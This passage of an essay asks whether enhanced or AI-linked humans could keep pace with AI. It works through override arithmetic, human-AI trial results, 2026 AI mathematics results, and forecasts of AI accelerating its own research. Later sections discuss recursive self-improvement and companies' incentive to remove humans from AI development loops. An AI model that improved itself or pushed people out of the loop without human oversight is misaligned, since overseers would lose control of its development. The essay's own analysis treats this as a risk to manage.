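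More electrodes would raise these rates, but Bostrom identified a deeper problem: each brain develops its own way of representing the world, whereas computers can exchange files because they use the same formats. Two people would need a translator between their private codes, and language already does that job. AI might in principle learn to translate directly, given enough recordings from both brains. The animal experiments are not evidence either way, because they passed only a simple signal whose meaning the researchers had fixed.

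### Copying a brain

The uploaded hybrid avoids the limits of the link because it has no living brain to connect to. Making one means scanning a brain in enough detail, turning the scan into a working model and running the model on a computer. Scientists have made the most progress on scanning. In 2024 a large collaboration published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In 2025 another mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing about half a billion synapses.

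In 2024, a team from Harvard and Google published images of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, which took up 1,400 terabytes. The whole brain is about 1.2 million times larger, so images of it at the same resolution would take up roughly 1.7 billion terabytes.

The mind itself may need much less. Zheng and Meister calculate that describing the strength of every synapse would take at most 50 terabytes. They also estimate that even someone who absorbed 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years would collect less than four gigabytes, and that the genome adds less than one. If they are right, everything that makes a person an individual would fit on a cheap memory stick. But no one knows how to find those few gigabytes among the synapses, so a scanner would still have to record everything.

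Modelling is harder. Biologists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986. No one has produced a simulation that behaves like the living worm in all respects, because the diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience. A 2024 simulation of the fly brain, which used very simple model neurons, correctly predicted many of the cells involved in feeding and grooming. This suggests that wiring alone explains some built-in behaviour. But an uploaded hybrid would also need a particular person's memories and skills, which depend on the details that the fly model leaves out.

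Faster AI could help with all of this, since software is good at tracing neurons through millions of images. But it wouldn't change the scanning methods behind these maps, which cut preserved tissue into extremely thin slices, so the person would have to be dead before the copying began.

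## Whether a person adds anything to an advanced AI

Better genes and faster implants would improve the human half of a hybrid, but that helps only if the system still gains from having a human half, which is the third premise of the argument for hybrids. Researchers can already test this premise on paired hybrids. People usually do better with a good AI than without one. But when the AI is the stronger partner, the pair usually does worse than the AI would alone.

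### Scoring a pair against its better half

Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70 percent of cases correctly, an AI diagnoses 80 percent, and the two together manage 76 percent. The hospital can truthfully report that AI raised its doctor's accuracy by six points, but using the AI alone would have raised accuracy by ten. Synergy means that the pair does better than either does alone, which here would require a score above 80 percent.

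Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, express this as an index:

**gain = (pair − better partner) / better partner**

The hospital's gain is (0.76 − 0.80) / 0.80, or −5 percent. In their example, an engineer finds the cause of a fault 70 percent of the time, an AI 80 percent and the pair 92 percent, for a gain of 15 percent. A pair can score well even as the person becomes less capable alone. They call a gain amplification only if the person stays as capable without the AI, and they would check this by switching the AI off from time to time and testing the person alone. If the AI takes over the reasoning and the person's own ability declines, they call the arrangement delegation.

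Di Santi and Florida then simulated 1,000 people who either did each task themselves, and learned from it, or used an AI and learned very little. They tried 2,640 combinations of settings, and the pair never beat the better partner, even when nobody lost any skill. The reason is simple. A simulated person who used the AI handed in the AI's work, so their own ability could not affect the result. The researchers then changed the rule for assisted work to:

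**assisted performance = Q_A + αQ_HQ_A**

Q_A is how well the AI does alone, Q_H is how well the person does alone, and α is how strongly each helps the other. The added interaction term, αQ_HQ_A, is zero if the person has no ability (Q_H = 0) or if the way the two work together makes that ability useless (α = 0). With this term, the pair beat the better partner in 556 of 1,215 runs, all with an AI reliability of 0.5 or 0.7. The pair never did so when the AI's reliability was 0.9.

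The simulation included no humans, and adding a bonus for cooperation was bound to produce some successful pairs. It is more useful for clarifying the argument for hybrids. Supporters of that argument have to name some way the person improves on the AI's answer that will keep working as the AI gets better.

### The arithmetic of overruling

The most common way is for the AI to propose an answer and the person to accept or overrule it. Let a be the probability that the AI is right. Let f be the rate at which the person wrongly overrules correct answers, and c the rate at which the person repairs wrong ones. Then:

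**pair's accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c**

The pair beats the AI only if (1 − a)c is greater than af, meaning that the person repairs more answers than they spoil.

An AI that is right 95 percent of the time gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong. If a person fixes half of those mistakes, the two together do better than the AI alone only if the person spoils at most 24 of the 950 correct answers. So f, the share of correct answers the person spoils, has to stay below 2.6 percent. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time, it makes only ten mistakes and the person fixes five, so f has to stay below 0.5 percent.

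| AI's accuracy | Mistakes per 1,000 | Repaired if c = 0.5 | f must stay below | Gain if f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 12.5% | 10 points |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 5.6% | 5 points |
| 95% | 50 | 25 | 2.6% | 2.5 points |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.5 points |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.05 points |

For the person to improve accuracy, c/f must exceed a/(1 − a). The person must be more than 19 times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one with the 95 percent AI, and more than 99 times as likely with the 99 percent AI. Someone who overrules yes-or-no answers at random repairs and spoils at the same rate, and so lowers accuracy whenever the AI is right more than half the time.

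Being clever in general isn't enough to meet this condition. A brilliant specialist who makes the same mistakes as a diagnostic AI can't help it, but a nurse who is far less accurate than the AI could, if the AI's mistakes come from something she can see, such as a mislabelled scan.

The model treats all mistakes as equally bad, so it understates the value of human reviewers in some jobs. If each mistake the person repairs would have done 20 times as much harm as each one they introduce, f can rise to about 10 percent even with the 99 percent AI. The model also assumes that the person's objection is final. When someone can check the objection, a mistaken one only wastes time. In mathematics, a computer can do this if the proof is written in Lean, a formal language that lets it check every step, though this also leaves few mistakes for a human reviewer to catch.

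### Chess teams and the first hundred experiments

Chess players were the first to seriously try pairing people with computers. Vinge proposed in 1993 that tournaments admit human-computer teams, and this soon happened. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and each could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3.

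Supporters of hybrids often cite a 2005 online chess tournament that admitted any mixture of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers against a field that included grandmasters with their own machines. Kasparov attributed their success to a better method of working with the computers.

That advantage depended on chess programs that were very strong overall but had weaknesses a person could learn. Stronger programs lack most of those weaknesses, and today even a grandmaster who overrules a top program usually picks a worse move. Correspondence chess still lets players use computers, and almost all games in its top events are now draws. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, so a person has little left to add. Research has no such ceiling, which is a good reason not to apply the chess result to it directly.

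Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments from many fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had tested the person alone, the AI alone and the pair. On average, the pair did 0.64 standard deviations better than the person alone and 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

The most important factor was whether the person or the AI performed better alone. When the person did, the pair outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did, the pair did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, so the override model fits these systems well.

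In one set of similarly designed tests, people made AI answers less accurate on one task and more accurate on another. An AI identified 73 percent of fake hotel reviews correctly, people identified 55 percent, and people who saw the AI's answers identified 69 percent. They therefore introduced four more errors than they corrected per 100 reviews. On photographs of birds, an AI also scored 73 percent, but people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 mistakes per 100 photographs. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

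Showing people the AI's confidence, or an explanation of its answer, made no significant difference on average, but the kind of task did. Pairs lost 0.27 standard deviations when choosing among fixed options and gained 0.19 when creating something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain is based on only 34 results and could be zero. The analysis leaves out problems that neither partner could attempt alone, where supporters of hybrids would most expect a benefit. Almost all the AI in these experiments predates today's chatbots.

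### Trials of newer systems

One of the newer medical trials compared an AI working alone with clinicians using it. Daniel McDuff and colleagues at Google reported in 2025 on 20 clinicians who worked through 302 difficult published cases. The AI alone listed the correct diagnosis among its top ten in 59 percent of cases. Clinicians who used it did so in 52 percent, and those who used a search engine did so in 44 percent. The AI therefore helped the clinicians, but their lists were still less accurate than the AI's own.

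In 2025, Ethan Goh and colleagues tested a different skill, deciding how to treat and manage patients. Among 92 doctors, those with access to GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the doctors who used it. The study therefore found no sign that the doctors added anything, though its estimate was too imprecise to rule out that they raised or lowered the score modestly.

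A Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening divided the work more carefully. An AI rated the scans of about 53,000 women, half of those in the trial, and sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. This method found 29 percent more cancers than the usual practice of having two radiologists read every scan, and cut the number of readings by 44 percent. The result strongly supports using AI, but the trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists contributed.

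The same gap weakens the evidence on forecasting. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people to predict events with the help of AI, and found that those given either of two stronger assistants were 24 to 28 percent more accurate than those given a weaker model. But one of the stronger assistants had been instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates, so some of the benefit may have come just from having to discuss the question.

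In early 2025, the evaluation group METR ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster. METR's follow-up in February 2026 estimated that returning participants were now about 18 percent faster with AI, although the margin of error included zero. METR suspected that the real gain was larger, because some programmers didn't submit tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The original trial shows that users' own impressions, which most people rely on to judge whether AI helps them, can be wrong.

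Laboratory science differs because a chatbot needs a person to do the physical work. In a trial that the research group Active Site published in 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of biology techniques. About 5 percent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet, and the AI made no measurable difference to the main result. Most of the novices probably failed for lack of practice at the bench.

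All these trials tested models at least a year older than the best ones of late 2026. Where a doctor or programmer barely kept up with the AI in a trial, the best current models are probably ahead on their own.

### When AI levels people and when it favours experts

AI can change the gaps in performance between people even when human-AI pairs show no synergy. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (An, 2025) reviews studies in which AI narrowed these gaps. Among 5,179 customer-service agents, AI assistance raised productivity by 14 percent on average and by 34 percent for the least skilled. Among about 444 professionals doing writing tasks, it reduced the spread in quality. The paper attributes the narrowing to the competent standard answer that AI supplies on routine work, which helps beginners much more than experts.

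An expects the opposite on complex work. Experts ask better questions, notice when a plausible answer is wrong and know how to correct it. In the override model, they have a higher c and a lower f. Chatbots also tend to agree with the user, so an expert's correction improves the answer, while a beginner's mistaken one may ruin it. An's own evidence for this half of the theory is informal observation of 10 to 20 colleagues at a software company, which An presents as a source of hypotheses.

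Better support comes from an experiment by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, who gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. Owners who had been doing well improved their performance by about 15 percent, while those who had been struggling did about 8 percent worse. Both groups received similar advice, but the struggling owners asked about harder problems. A study of 758 management consultants found a different danger. Consultants who used AI on a task chosen to be beyond its ability were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

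Some summaries of this subject still cite a 2024 paper reporting that AI helped the best materials scientists most. MIT, where its author was a student, announced in 2025 that it had no confidence in the data.

None of this shows that experts improve on the AI, since an expert can gain more from it than anyone else and still be less capable than it is. An replies that expert judgment becomes more valuable as AI takes over more routine work, because the most valuable tasks always lie just beyond what AI can do. That holds only while experts can do those tasks better than AI, which mathematicians began to doubt in 2026.

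### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics comes close to a fair test for a mind beyond historical genius, because able people had failed at the problems for decades and a computer can check the answers. The year's main results also differ in how much people contributed.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's staff heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar award. They ran a new internal model on all the open ones.

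The staff asked some groups of AI agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to find a counterexample. Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems, showed them the Euler result and used the company's Codex tool to pass the best ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof 88 hours after the start, and a second model translated it into Lean in another 17 hours. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes.

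The staff acted as research managers. They chose the problem, divided resources among several approaches, and shifted resources when one looked promising. OpenAI's account doesn't mention any mathematical idea from them, and Codex combined the agents' ideas.

Quanta Magazine reported that the announcement came 12 hours after one by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI's announcement started a dispute over credit. The two men had solved the Euler problem for a fluid with a smooth outside force, and OpenAI later realised that the rumour had been about them. It acknowledges their priority on that result and says that neither its staff nor its agents saw their work before publication. But it can't rule out that anonymised data from the two men's use of its products helped to improve its models, which would mean that the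 agents had a little more human help than their prompts show.

Buckmaster and Alpöge worked more like a hybrid. For the September result, they started from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's method, which produces a breakdown by repeatedly adding small, rapid ripples to a flow. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted that the arguments had significant AI input and that the authors had spent weeks reworking them.

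OpenAI's proof also needed a smooth outside force. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge, with heavy use of AI, proved a stronger result, that a Navier–Stokes flow can break down without any outside force. They found an approximate solution numerically, then proved that an exact one lies close by. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes this strategy as one of the routes that experts expected.

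Comparing the two mathematicians and their AI with the 10,000 agents doesn't show whether the mathematicians gave the AI an advantage, because more than two months had passed, models had improved, and nobody ran the same AI on the problem without them. The Euler equations provide a closer comparison. In September, OpenAI's agents reported a breakdown with no outside force. Buckmaster, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu proved one in November, and their proof stands out because people can read it.

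Anthropic's result in computer science involved even less human help. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables, is satisfied. Most experts believed that the time needed for the hardest cases must grow exponentially with n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this with a method whose running time grows more slowly. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input. It used 14 million tokens, about one nine-thousandth of the number OpenAI's agents used on Navier–Stokes. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and the paper carries the label "Human understanding: some parts". An OpenAI model independently produced a similar result at about the same time, which suggests that the result didn't depend on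 any particular person.

The search for elliptic curves of high rank is the best case for human ideas. These curves have equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and a curve's rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its solutions in fractions. Mathematicians have searched for high ranks for decades. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. In August 2026 Alpöge and Ava Howell, a systems engineer, announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* reports that Claude took days to beat a record that had taken people years.

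The record rank for an elliptic curve is now at least 32. By November, searchers had examined roughly ten billion billion curves and found three that reach it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. All the new curves came from Elkies's 2006 technique of slicing a particular surface in the right way. Samuel Li, a microchip engineer who studies number theory as a hobby, has since found several other surfaces that work. But nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and Quanta Magazine found no sign that any person or computer has the new idea needed to find out.

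| Result | Question | Method | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a force | OpenAI's staff, from a famous list | AI agents, with staff directing resources | Lean |
| Navier–Stokes without a force | Buckmaster and Alpöge | a route experts expected, developed with heavy AI use | Lean |
| 3-SAT | a well-known open problem | Claude, without human input | Lean |
| Elliptic curves of rank 30 to 32 | a decades-old contest | Elkies's technique, with AI-aided searches | computer calculation |

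People posed the question in all four cases. The method came from people in one case, from AI in two and from both in the other. Computers did all the formal checking, which leaves people to understand the results, which Tao calls digesting them. That can be a large job. For his other November result, Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but the enormous proof exists only in Lean. Mathematicians are still trying to extract its strategy.

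### Losing the ability to check

The override model treats the person's skill as fixed, but using AI may reduce it. Erler and Müller discuss the fear that people who hand over their reasoning to AI will lose the ability to reason. They reply, in part, that many skills aren't worth keeping. Someone who lets a good adviser invest his retirement savings never learns to invest, and may be right not to care. That reply is reasonable for a customer, but not for a hybrid whose human member is there to catch the AI's mistakes.

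Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how experienced doctors at four Polish clinics performed colonoscopies without AI, before and after the clinics introduced an AI that points out growths. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 percent of those examined without it afterwards. The researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

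Randomised experiments with learners have found similar results. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Compared with students who had no chatbot, those given an ordinary one did 48 percent better in practice sessions but 17 percent worse in a later exam without it. In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those who used AI were not significantly faster, and they scored 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those who didn't use it.

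The loss depends on how people use the AI. A second group of Turkish students had a version that gave hints instead of answers, and most of the harm disappeared. This supports another of Erler and Müller's replies, that an adviser can prompt people to think for themselves instead of giving them a conclusion. But such an adviser is slower, and someone under pressure to finish will want one that gives the answer.

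If skill loss cuts the share of an AI's mistakes that a person repairs from 50 to 25 percent, the share of correct answers they can overrule before doing more harm than good also halves. With an AI that is 95 percent accurate, it falls from 2.6 to 1.3 percent. Better AI also gives reviewers less practice. Someone who checks 100 answers a week from an AI that is 99 percent accurate will encounter about one mistake, and may miss it.

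### Goals, taste and closer partnership

Defenders of the human role reply that solving problems is only part of intellectual work. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue that OpenAI gave mathematicians an answer to the Navier–Stokes question but not yet a solution. A Lean proof shows that a statement is true, but mathematicians also want an argument they can understand, connect to other ideas and build on. Even if AI provided such an argument, people would still develop concepts, choose new questions and decide what is beautiful or deep.

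Tao had raised a related worry five days before OpenAI's announcement. Solving the Navier–Stokes problem has little direct practical use, because engineers and forecasters already know how well their simulations work. The problem was valuable because solving it should lead to new mathematics, and Tao (2026) feared that a mostly AI-generated answer could spoil it for that purpose.

These are strong arguments for keeping mathematicians but weaker ones for hybrids, because a person can want to understand a proof without helping to find it. Similarly, a patient gives a surgeon the reason to operate without adding to the surgeon's skill. If AI systems make new discoveries from proofs that no human has understood, human understanding will still matter to humans but will no longer limit progress.

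Taste is a better candidate, since choosing a fruitful question is part of making a discovery. Researchers can test whether people remain better at it, but the question is still open. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) gave experts in language technology pairs of research ideas and asked which had worked better when tested. The experts were right 49 percent of the time, no better than chance, and a specially trained AI was right 64 percent of the time. The test was small and covered one fast-moving field, and predicting which idea will score higher is a much narrower skill than recognising a deep question. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that human taste will remain better than AI's.

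The other reply is that current human-AI pairs are too loosely connected to show what a true hybrid could do. This reply has some merit. In nearly all the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, the person simply judged a finished answer. Only three assigned each partner separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was a gain of 0.22 standard deviations, but it was too uncertain to rule out a loss. Buckmaster and Alpöge worked with AI over months, which is much closer to what Licklider had in mind than approving one answer at a time.

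A closer connection between a person and an AI would help if the person has relevant knowledge that never reaches the AI, but it would not by itself make the person better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Enhancement might, but the AI's progress matters more. If an AI is right 95 percent of the time, a person who repairs half its mistakes improves on its accuracy as long as they wrongly overrule fewer than about 2.6 percent of its correct answers. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time, even an enhanced person who repairs every mistake has to wrongly overrule fewer than about 1 percent of its correct answers.

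## Whether enhanced people could arrive before AI leaves them behind

Because AI keeps getting more accurate, when enhanced people start work matters as much as how able they are. An embryo that parents choose in early 2027 could be born by the end of that year, leave school around 2045 and finish a doctorate in about 2052. Great talent shortens this only a little. Von Neumann got his doctorate at 22, an age this child would reach in late 2049. Heavily edited researchers would come later, with the first starting work around 2080, since Visscher and colleagues thought it might be possible to edit tens or hundreds of disease variants in about 30 years.

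Implants go into adults, so there is no wait for a child to grow up, but trials are slow. Surgeons tried the first cochlear implants in 1961, and the FDA approved one in 1984. Deep brain stimulation for tremor took about ten years to reach approval, from 1987 to 1997. Neuralink first implanted its device in a person in January 2024 and has only now received permission for a pivotal trial. If that trial and the FDA's review last until 2030, and a trial in healthy adults takes another five years, the first healthy customers would have surgery in about 2035. That estimate is optimistic, because healthy people have more to lose from brain surgery and less to gain. Reaching large numbers of people takes even longer. Cochlear implants, which don't enter the brain, needed almost four decades after approval to reach a million people.

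AI companies replace their models within months. OpenAI's two big base models of 2026 were five to six months apart, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment thread on the forum LessWrong. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, though these were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). At two generations a year, AI will go through about 50 generations before the person born from the 2027 embryo has a doctorate.

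The evaluation group METR rates AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length has recently doubled about every 3.5 months, or grown roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, AI would go from tasks that take one working day to tasks that take a forty-year career in four years. At the older rate of 3.3 times a year, it would take just under eight. The tasks are mostly software, and METR counts a length as reached when the AI succeeds half the time, so the trend provides little evidence about a career in biology. But growth would have to slow enormously for AI not to reach career-length tasks by 2052.

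### Hsu's schedule on his own dates

Hsu took his dates for AI, human level around 2050 and superhuman level less than 30 years later, from a poll by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Respondents gave even odds of human-level AI by some time between 2040 and 2050, and Hsu used the late end of that range. In Nautilus, he compared confidence in such forecasts to that of islanders who find wartime wreckage and imagine they could soon make aluminium propellers.

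He expected editing to have begun by 2050. Children edited that year would start research around 2075, at most five years before the superhuman machines. So even on the dates in his essay, enhanced people would lead only briefly. For them to drive change for a hundred years, as he predicted, superhuman AI would have to arrive much later than the poll suggested.

Hsu gave two reasons why biology might keep up with AI. Genomics was advancing quickly, and he thought ethical concerns would slow engineers once machines reached human level, because rebooting a sentient being with memories is different from rebooting an operating system. Ethical concerns have had little effect so far, since companies still retrain and retire models every few months.

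### A loop with people in it and a loop without

In Hsu's feedback loop, abler people improve the research that produces the next, still abler generation. Each turn has to wait for the research, then for the clinic, and then for the children to grow up:

**time per turn = research + clinic + growing up**

If research takes five years, clinical work two and growing up 25, one cycle takes 32 years. AI that made the research ten times faster would shorten the cycle by only 14 percent, to 27.5 years, because most of the time is spent growing up. Making the research instantaneous would save another six months.

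In Good's intelligence explosion, a newly built machine can start designing its successor immediately, whereas a child takes about 25 years to become a researcher. If each machine takes six months to produce its successor, 50 rounds of improvement fit into those 25 years. Even if enhancement doubled people's research ability every generation, which would be a very large gain, machines would keep up by improving 1.4 percent per round. At 5 percent per round, they would improve more than elevenfold.

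The speed of the machine loop doesn't determine whether it keeps accelerating. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the loop into three stages. More capable AI does more research work, the extra work increases the total research effort, which also needs computing power for experiments, and more effort produces more capable AI. In a simplified version, multiplying the strengths of the three stages gives the size of each gain relative to the last. If the first gain is 10 points and the ratio is 0.8, the gains shrink towards zero and the total never exceeds 50. At a ratio of 1.2, the total is about 260 points after ten turns. One weak stage can keep the ratio below one, as would happen if AI greatly multiplied research labour but a shortage of computers for experiments wasted most of it.

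People also slow the machine loop as long as they have to steer it. If their part takes a fifth of each cycle, even infinitely fast AI can make the loop only five times faster. A company racing its competitors therefore has a reason to remove people from the loop, and may prefer a good-enough machine to a hybrid that does better work more slowly.

The number of AIs matters as well as their speed, because an enhanced person could be cleverer than any single copy of an AI and still do very little of the total work. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind paper, *From AGI to ASI*, which considers AI that never gets beyond human level. In that scenario, a thousand copies, growing tenfold a year as computing power expands, would become 100 million in five years. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that so many fast copies with shared knowledge would together amount to a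 superintelligence.

### Forecasts in November 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI as good as the best AI researchers within a couple of years and as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind because AI solved famous math problems even though it was still poor at asking deep questions. He argues that this weakness matters less in AI research because, while mathematicians want to understand, AI labs mainly want to know whether a new training recipe works, and they can find out by trying it.

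Patel hosted a debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), in which Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation. Erdil saw around a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, put the chance above 50 percent. They differ mainly over whether AI can keep improving itself with a fixed stock of computers. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect ten years of progress in six months.

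Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, argued that the Industrial Revolution required changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower, and that AI would likewise be only one of many changes. The title puts AGI at about 2055. If that date and Erdil's present median refer to roughly the same thing, a prominent sceptic has made his forecast about 15 years earlier in the space of a year and a half.

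| Event | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Paired hybrids at work | already | people use AI through a screen |
| AI matches the best experts in every field | by 2030 | Patel |
| First implants for healthy customers | about 2035 | optimistic schedule above |
| Full automation | 2040 | Erdil's median |
| Embryo chosen in 2027 becomes a researcher | about 2052 | ordinary schooling |
| Superhuman AI, as Hsu assumed in 2015 | before 2080 | Müller and Bostrom's poll |
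| Heavily edited embryo becomes a researcher | about 2080 | 30 years of development, then 25 of growing up |

Erdil's median of 2040 means he gives even odds to a later date. His view therefore leaves some chance that people born in the late 2020s will start working in time, while Patel's leaves almost none.

### How much AI is speeding up its own development

Both forecasts depend on whether AI research has already begun to accelerate. METR spent three months inside Anthropic investigating this, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its findings. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the change. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although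 Anthropic redacted part of that analysis.

METR's findings persuaded Davidson mainly that more capable AI supplies much more research labour than he had thought. They only slightly changed his view of how much computing power limits progress. Anthropic's progress sped up even though its training compute didn't grow any faster, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. A shortage of computing power could still cap progress at several times today's pace, and he thinks an intelligence explosion "could still go either way".

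In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed, but in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI trained them by large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and gets rewarded for success. Nobody credited coding agents for that speedup, because they were still too weak. Anthropic's doubling in late 2025 may be the same one-off gain, a year later. If so, it is weak evidence that AI is speeding up AI development. Epoch AI also found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. The exception was a measure that allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

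Google has given mixed evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research. In October, its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration, although AI was automating some parts of the work at Google DeepMind with people still involved. On 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports. He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Both statements can be true if AI does a lot of the work but people still limit the pace. The October report is the better evidence because it describes an assessment, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining a run of product launches.

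On 22 November, OpenAI released another kind of measurement, the pretraining loss of its models, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster.

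Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing among. If the logarithm is natural, perplexity used to fall by 2 percent a year and now falls by 14 percent.

The break might show AI improving AI, but gw has another explanation that fits the public facts. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Applying a backlog of human ideas with computing power that was already available would produce a steep fall followed by a slower one.

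Loss is also a poor guide to what a finished model can do. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The reverse may be happening now, since two indices of capability show no break to match the one in loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, which is possible because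 OpenAI's test set is small.

The case that AI already speeds up AI research is fairly good, mainly because of METR's work at Anthropic, but the case for a runaway explosion is much weaker. Even without an explosion, enhanced people would arrive in time only if AI stayed short of the best human experts for another quarter of a century. At the present rate of progress, AI would probably reach that level sooner.

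### Whether anything could close the gap

AI could plausibly speed up the biology too, by searching for the variants that cause a trait, designing better editing tools and decoding brain signals with less calibration. But it can't shorten a pregnancy, a childhood or a ten-year check for side effects, and it can't analyse the million genomes with reliable test scores until someone collects them.

If Patel is right about 2030, AI could do far more than this. Millions of copies of a system as good as the best neuroscientists might find a way to enhance adults that would have taken human researchers decades to find. But by then AI would already match the best experts without an enhanced partner. People who wanted minds far beyond Newton's might still get them, but AI would have made the necessary discoveries without the help of such minds.

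The best argument for implants over enhancing embryos is that enhancing adults directly would remove the 25-year wait. A device that worked in 2035 would arrive before Erdil's median, though after Patel's date. But no implant has yet made a healthy person better at solving problems, and editing genes in an adult brain is further off. Supporters would have to find an enhancement that works and get it through trials in about a decade.

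The remaining possibility is to slow AI down on purpose, which the leading companies were discussing openly by late 2026. Pachocki offered the loss data as a basis for this. In reply, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He described the proposal as a set of common limits, with each lab committing not to cross the next one until it can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

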